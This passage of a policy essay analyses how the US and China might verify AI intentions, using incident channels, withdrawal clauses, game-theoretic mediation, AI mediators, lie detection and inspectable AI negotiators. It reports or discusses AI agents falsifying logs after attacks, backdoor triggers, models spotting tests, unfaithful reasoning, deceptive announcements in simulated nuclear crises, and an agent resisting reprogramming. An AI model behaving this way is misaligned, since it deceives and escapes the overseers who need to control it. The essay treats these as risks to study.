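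Some American statements are more believable because they are unfriendly. At the Shenzhen summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The United States had also tightened chip controls three days before the leaders met. A government trying to falsely reassure China would be unlikely to do either. Chinese officials can therefore be fairly confident that the United States wants to stay ahead, but they still don't know what it would do once it was far ahead.

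The incident channel could produce better evidence if the two governments use it. Setting it up would take more effort than announcing it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

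A government that used the channel to admit that one of its AI systems had escaped would embarrass itself and reveal a weakness. A rival that had not yet discovered the problem would learn more from one such admission than from the agreement to create the channel. But a hostile government could launch a cyberattack and report it as an accident. Investigators would want to see the system's logs, but even those might be falsified, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs.

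Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit may have achieved about as much as relations between the two countries currently allow, but he still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence. One precedent is the US hotline to Moscow, which CSET notes benefited the United States after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding even if neither side learns anything about the other's long-term plans.

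Several weak signals can add up to a stronger one, but they add less when they share a cause. If an aggressive country were 90% as likely as a restrained one to produce each of five acts, and the acts were independent, seeing all five would lower the estimated probability that the country is aggressive from 30% to 20%. The acts of 2026 were not independent. The July attack and the alarm that followed it probably contributed to OpenAI's pauses, the evaluators, the accord and the incident channel. An aggressive country and a restrained one would have been under the same pressure, so Chinese officials shouldn't count each act as independent evidence.

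### Notice of withdrawal

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, a withdrawal clause could require a government to announce a change of plan before acting on it. Several arms control treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of that state. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice.

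Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that limits the computing power used in training. He imagines a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up with the members and starting to build data centres. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started could withdraw in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short by past standards. Of 86 international agreements, about 28% had a notice period no longer than this.

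Finke chose this period to suit the member that wants to leave, but the members that stay need time too. Suppose a forbidden training run takes three months, and China would need six months to restart its own programme after learning that the United States was leaving. Four months' notice gives China seven months in total, which is enough. But the United States could use the notice period to build data centres and prepare training data, which a limit on training alone would not forbid. If these preparations cut the run to one month, China would have only five months. Inspectors would therefore need to stay until the notice expired, and ideally they would watch preparations as well as training.

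A state that gives notice of withdrawal has clearly changed its plans, but it hasn't necessarily become aggressive. In Finke's scenario, a peaceful member would leave for fear of the outsider. The withdrawal clause can help others judge the state's motive if it requires the state to give a reason they can check. If the state blamed a new data centre in a third country, inspectors or satellites could look for the building. President George W. Bush's stated reason for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 was harder to check. He said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states, but Russia could not verify how the United States would use those defences later.

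A hostile state might not give notice. It could cheat, or it could stop complying without formally leaving, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START and accused the United States of violations. The absence of notice is therefore only weak evidence that a rival's plans haven't changed.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI, partly because states' use of such clauses has been controversial. He also proposes that the agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension. A fixed end date gives everyone years of warning, but he points out that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend those years preparing to race. Without a withdrawal clause, however, a government that had decided to leave would have no agreed way to say so, and its rival might first hear of the decision from an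 inspector the government had turned away.

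## AI mediators and AI negotiators whose aims can be inspected

A government might admit its true position to a listener that was certain never to repeat it. An AI mediator could hear both rivals in confidence, read their records or question their officials, and tell the two governments only what settlement it recommends. More radically, each government could hand the bargaining to an AI agent and let its rival examine the agent's weights or code.

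### Why a mediator should keep secrets

Human mediators already work partly this way, as Henry Kissinger did when he shuttled between Middle Eastern governments in the early 1970s and Jimmy Carter did at Camp David. The mediator hears each side privately, then brings them together and proposes a settlement. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies a mediator that has no army, no money and no information except what the two sides choose to tell it. Such a mediator can still make war less likely by controlling what each side learns about the other.

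Suppose each of two rivals is strong with probability 0.6 and weak with probability 0.4, and only that rival knows which. A strong side always beats a weak one, and two sides of the same type have an equal chance of winning. Fighting destroys a quarter of the prize, so a strong side expects 0.75 of the prize from fighting a weak one and 0.375 from fighting another strong one. Fey and Ramsay's test implies that no voluntary procedure can rule out war in this case.

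Without any talks, a strong side might demand 0.75 and a weak side 0.25. Two weak sides would split the remainder and end up with half each. Two strong sides would fight, because their demands add up to 1.5. The risk of war is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

Now suppose the two sides first tell each other whether they are strong. Two strong sides would rather split the prize equally than fight. But if they always did so, weak sides would claim to be strong. When both sides claim to be strong, they could instead draw lots, splitting the prize equally with a one in six chance and fighting otherwise. A weak side then expects a payoff of 0.35 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it has no reason to lie. The risk of war falls to 30%.

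A mediator can do better. When one side is strong and the other weak, it recommends 0.75 for the strong side two times in three, and an equal split otherwise. When both are strong, it recommends an equal split four times in nine, and otherwise announces that the talks have failed. When both are weak, it always recommends an equal split.

A strong side that is offered half doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak. It can work out that the rival has a two in three chance of being strong, so fighting is worth 2/3 × 0.375 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.5, and accepting is no worse. If the mediator had told it that the rival was weak, it would have held out for 0.75. This secrecy also makes bluffing less profitable, since a weak side that claims to be strong no longer gets 0.75 every time it meets another weak side. The mediator can therefore let more pairs of strong sides settle without tempting weak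 ones to lie, which lowers the risk of war to 20%.

| | Risk of war | Weak side's average payoff | Strong side's average payoff | Gain from being strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 36% | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| Direct talks | 30% | 0.35 | 0.5375 | 0.1875 |
| Mediator that conceals | 20% | 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.125 |

The last column matters if a weak side can secretly arm and become strong. If arming costs 0.18, it is worthwhile only for a side that expects direct talks. If arming costs 0.15, it is worthwhile unless the side expects a mediator. Direct talks make a strong side safer, which gives a weak side a reason to arm.

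Meirowitz and colleagues show that this effect can be large. In their model, when arming is neither too cheap nor too expensive, direct talks increase arming so much that war becomes more likely overall than it would be without talks. Mediation reduces both arming and war compared with direct talks, even though the mediator arrives after the weapons are built and tries only to settle the current dispute.

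Meirowitz and colleagues add that "strength" could also stand for resolve. A government would then "arm" by appointing belligerent officials or by using propaganda to make its people more willing to fight. If Washington and Beijing expected to settle their differences over AI in direct talks, each might first fill its negotiating team with hawks. Meirowitz and colleagues leave the question of whether inspections would make arming more or less attractive to future research.

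### When the talks are supposed to fail

The mediator keeps the two sides honest partly by letting some talks fail. This is hard when the mediator knows that both sides are strong and would accept half each. A kind-hearted mediator would propose the equal split every time. But once governments expected that, a weak side could raise its average payoff above 0.5 by claiming to be strong, and the mediator could no longer trust what either side reported.

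Software could stick to the rule. In this example it would need only a few lines of code and a source of random numbers that neither side could rig, so both governments could check it themselves. But the governments would also have to stick to the rule. Talks fail here only when both sides have said they are strong, so both can infer from the failure that they should split the prize rather than fight. Meirowitz and colleagues assume that the sides commit to the mediator's procedure and don't negotiate outside it, but two governments on the brink of war would probably negotiate directly.

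A little lying can also greatly increase the risk of war. If one weak side in ten claimed to be strong, a strong side that was offered half would expect slightly more, 0.503, from refusing. If every strong side refused, the risk of war would rise from 20% to 55%. A mediator could leave itself a margin for error, but only by giving up some of its advantage over direct talks.

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), pairs of participants negotiated over a resource, and each participant's secret strength determined the payoffs if they fought. Participants lied less to a mediator than to each other, as the theory predicts. But they didn't settle more often with a mediator than without one, even when the mediator was a computer following the theoretically best procedure. Casella and colleagues explain that the most peaceful outcome is very sensitive to small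 departures from honesty. Governments might come closer to that outcome because they have more time to think, but they also have more practice at lying.

### What an AI mediator could add

The clearest advantage of an AI mediator over a human one is confidentiality. A human mediator can be bribed or followed, or may later publish what they learned. An AI mediator could run on a computer that both sides guard, send out one recommendation, and then be erased along with all the information it received. This would ease the transparency–security trade-off, because a government could give the mediator secrets that it would never show the other side's inspectors.

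Some information would still leak. In the example, a strong side that is offered 0.75 learns that its rival is weak. Both sides would also have to make sure the mediator wasn't hiding messages in its recommendations.

The other advantage is scale. A team of inspectors might read a few thousand documents, while many copies of an AI system could read every message a ministry had sent in ten years and report only whether they had found a plan to attack. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that AI might make real progress on questions such as what foreign leaders intend. He expects the best answers to remain probabilities, but thinks unbiased probabilities would be much better than estimates distorted by politics.

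A mediator that reads state secrets would have to be much more complicated than a few lines of code, so the two governments would find it harder to trust. Shulman compares the problem to finding backdoors in commercial software. If the CIA had put backdoors into Windows, Russia and China couldn't be sure of finding them all. An AI system could behave well until someone gave it a password, then start working for the other side.

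The governments could inspect the training data together and retrain the mediator from scratch to see whether they get the same weights. Shulman thinks this would help but wouldn't be enough, since programmers have hidden deliberate flaws even in code that anyone can read. The country with better AI may also refuse to hand over its best model, because that model is a large part of its bargaining power.

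Shulman suggests that the weaker country could use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger country's. Checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so a weaker model might catch a stronger one in a lie if the stronger one had to follow strict rules of evidence. In an experiment he mentions, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 try to slip secret flaws into computer programs, and the researchers' checks caught some of them but not all. That is encouraging for questions with evidence that both sides can examine, such as whether a proposed chip limit would prevent a certain training run. It helps less with a question about what a president wants, because the president holds most of the evidence.

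### Records, witnesses and undecided leaders

A mediator can only read the records that exist. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is aggressive, and only a third of aggressive rivals have written their plans down. If the mediator is sure to find any written plan but reports none, the estimate falls to 22%. If half of the rivals with written plans had replaced them with harmless ones before the mediator arrived, the estimate would fall only to 26%.

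Forging a whole government's records would be hard, because fake minutes would have to agree with calendars, budgets and the private messages of the supposed attendees. An AI mediator could compare them all. But a small group of leaders could hide its plan without forging anything by never writing it down.

The mediator could question officials instead. Most wouldn't know the plan, and a government could send witnesses it had misled, who would sincerely deny that the plan existed. A leader who hadn't decided how to use an AI lead could truthfully say so, then decide on conquest two years later.

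Shulman suggested a way around part of this problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He said one government can't always know what another is thinking, but it can see the situation the other faces. If experiments showed that advanced AI systems would try to overthrow both governments, each could expect the other to want to slow down to avoid being overthrown. A mediator could help by confirming that both governments had seen the same results.

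Shulman also warns that as safety measures improved, the risk might drop to 1% or 0.1%, and governments might treat that as zero and start racing again. The evidence would also show only that both governments feared losing control of AI, not what either would do with an AI that obeyed it. War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear arms control relied on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no similar basis for restraint. Without one, a mediator could have complete and truthful information from both sides and still find no agreement to recommend.

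### Catching liars

Shulman has also suggested lie detection as a way to verify limits on AI. It would be extremely useful if it worked, because a leader's plans may exist only in the leader's head.

Lie detection has so far been unreliable. People without equipment do little better than chance, judging correctly about 54% of the time in a well-known review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that polygraphs, which record signs of stress such as sweating and changes in breathing, do much better than chance but far from perfectly. It gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. Even a fairly accurate test, set to catch eight of the spies, would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

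AI hasn't yet solved the problem of hidden intentions. David Markowitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that when AI judged whether people in short interrogations were lying, it correctly identified 86% of the lies but only about 20% of the true statements, so it labeled most statements as lies whether or not they were true. If a government thought there was a 30% chance that its rival was aggressive, an accusation of lying from this system should raise that estimate only to 31%.

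The polygraph in the Research Council's illustration would be more informative. It catches 80% of liars and accuses 16% of honest people. Suppose we thought there was a 30% chance that a foreign government was aggressive. If an official who knew its plans denied aggressive intentions and passed the test, our estimate should fall to 9%. But if only a quarter of the officials from aggressive governments knew the plan, a pass should lower it only to 26%. The Research Council also warned that people might learn to beat the test, and intelligence services would have a strong reason to train their leaders to do so.

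Imperfect lie detection could be more useful for discouraging bluffs about strength or resolve. In the mediation example, the mediator could question any side that claims to be strong and end the talks if it detects a lie. If it caught at least 56% of bluffs and never accused an honest side, no side would gain by bluffing. The mediator could then recommend an equal split to every pair of strong sides, and nobody would fight. A mediator with the polygraph's error rates would sometimes end talks between honest governments. But if it ended the talks after 70% of its alarms and ignored the rest, the risk of war would be about 13%, compared with 20% for the mediator that relied on secrecy alone.

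This assumes that governments would tolerate the questioning. A president would have to let a machine partly built by a rival state question him about his most sensitive plans, and accept that it might wrongly conclude he was lying. It is hard to imagine Trump or Xi agreeing to this, though they might let it question their deputies.

### Letting AI agents bargain

If governments can't open their leaders' minds to inspection, they might let an AI system that is easier to inspect bargain for them. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how this could work. The model comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. In it, two agents, Alice and Bob, each commit to a program before they bargain. The program determines what the agent demands and what it does if the talks fail, and it can take the other agent's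 program into account.

For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. If Bob's program would accept anything, he gets nothing. If his program insists on half, they share equally. If Bob has already committed to demanding 70%, they fight, even though each can read exactly what the other will do.

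Readable programs can therefore create a new problem, because each agent may want to commit early to a high demand so that the other has to adapt. DiGiovanni points out that Alice might refuse to look at Bob's commitments for a while, because he has less reason to make an aggressive one if it can't influence her. Bob might do the same, and both might then lock in incompatible demands, so DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium.

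The model leaves out private information, and DiGiovanni doesn't expect including it to change which measures against AI conflict look most promising. Between governments, though, it matters a great deal whose resolve the program reveals.

In the earlier bargaining example, the weak B accepts as little as 0.35 if it is resolute and 0.10 if it is irresolute. Suppose B gives its agent an unbreakable instruction to reject anything below 0.35 and lets A read it. A offers 0.35, because any lower offer means a fight. But an irresolute B would give its agent the same instruction, since it would get 0.35 instead of 0.10, so A learns that the agent is resolute but not whether B is. The agent prevents the fight by tying B's hands, as a leader's public promise might.

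Like such promises, the two agents' instructions can clash, for example if A's agent insists on 0.70 and B's on 0.35. One possible remedy, which DiGiovanni lists among the abilities AI systems might develop, is to keep an agent's demands separate from a conditional offer to renegotiate them. Each agent here could promise to lower its demand by 0.025 if the other made the same promise. They would then settle at 0.675 and 0.325, and neither would have risked making a concession to an agent that refused to lower its demand.

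### Reading an agent's mind

Nobody can read a language model's lowest acceptable offer from a line of code, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that researchers can only partly explain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein worries that misjudgements are more likely with AI systems that people can't interpret and that may analyse information very differently from people. His subject is war between humans and AI, but a government facing a rival's AI negotiator would have much the same difficulty. Even after decades of studying Chinese or American diplomats, it would have to learn from scratch how the AI negotiates.

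Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, has made progress. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is good evidence that a government should ask to see inside a rival's agent instead of just interviewing it. But the three teams also had the training data, which a rival might refuse to share or might fake, and Anthropic wasn't trying as hard to hide the objective as an intelligence service would.

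In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that someone who trains certain simple models can plant a secret trigger that no practical test will reveal, even to a person who has all the weights. The proof doesn't cover today's large language models, but it suggests that an inspector who has a model's weights might still be unable to find everything in them.

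A government could also test how the agent behaved in thousands of practice negotiations, but an agent that recognised them as practice could behave far more generously in them than in a real one. Models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

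In 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal patterns linked to Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This interpretability method might give an inspector a more accurate picture of an agent, though only if the agent had no other way to recognise a test. The findings would also have to apply to the agent that negotiates, since its owner could retrain it after the inspection.

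### What models do in simulated crises

In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of imaginary nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

The models sometimes announced intentions they did not mean to carry out, though nobody had instructed them to deceive. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats provoked escalation more often than they produced concessions, and no model chose to give in. Conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other believable.

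That last result counts against inspectable agents, since it suggests that rivals who know each other to be serious may still fight. However, Payne's models bargained through verbal threats and couldn't read each other's weights or bind themselves to a program. A model may also have recognised that it was playing a game and used weapons it would not have used in a real war. The simulations show that an AI agent's announcements can be cheap talk, like a diplomat's, but not how agents would behave if they could prove what they were going to do.

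An inspector might read the agent's reasoning, which many models write out before they act. This would expose some lies, but the written reasoning isn't always complete. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. An agent could decide how far to push a rival for reasons it never wrote down.

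### The government behind the agent

Even if inspectors could read an agent's aims perfectly, its government could still overrule it. If B's agent rejects an offer of 0.10, an irresolute B would step in and accept, because it prefers 0.10 to a fight. A can foresee this, so it does better to offer 0.10 than 0.35 if it thinks there is more than a 3/8 chance that B would overrule its agent. This threshold is the same as when B had no agent, so the agent makes no difference. A must still guess whether B's government is resolute, and if it offers 0.10 to a resolute B, the two fight.

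The same is true of restraint. A country with a large AI lead could send an agent that wanted to leave the rival in peace, and the rival could confirm this by reading the agent's weights. But the agent's goodwill would give the rival little assurance if the country's president could dismiss the agent once the lead became decisive.

A government could give up its power to overrule the agent, but the agent would then have to resist its own side. Shulman makes the related point that AI soldiers can't protect a constitution by refusing illegal orders if they let someone illegally reprogram them to obey. A negotiator that could defend itself against reprogramming would be a more reliable partner for the rival, but much more dangerous if its makers had given it the wrong aims. After AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, few governments are likely to want one they can't switch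 off.

The rivals might go further and give a jointly built AI system enough military power to enforce their agreement against both of them. The American states set some precedent when they handed control of their most important forces to a federal government, but they could watch that government at work and vote it out. Rivals who shared an AI enforcer would need to check its weights, the tools they used to check them, and the people who built those tools. They would need only enough confidence to prefer the enforcer to the danger of going on without it. A government that expected to win the race would accept hardly any doubt, but it might accept quite a lot if it feared an imminent attack.

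A more modest solution is to make B's government lose something by overruling its agent. In the example, suppose there is an even chance that B is irresolute and that its government would lose 0.1 by stepping in. It might have to do so in public, for instance, or give up a deposit. A would then have to offer an irresolute B at least 0.20 to make stepping in worthwhile. With that offer, A expects 0.65 from the gamble, no more than it gets by offering 0.35 and avoiding any risk of war. A penalty slightly above 0.1 is therefore enough to make A choose peace. But B would have to convince A that it had no way to overrule the agent at a smaller loss, such as a secret password in the agent's weights or a second agent with the authority to sign.
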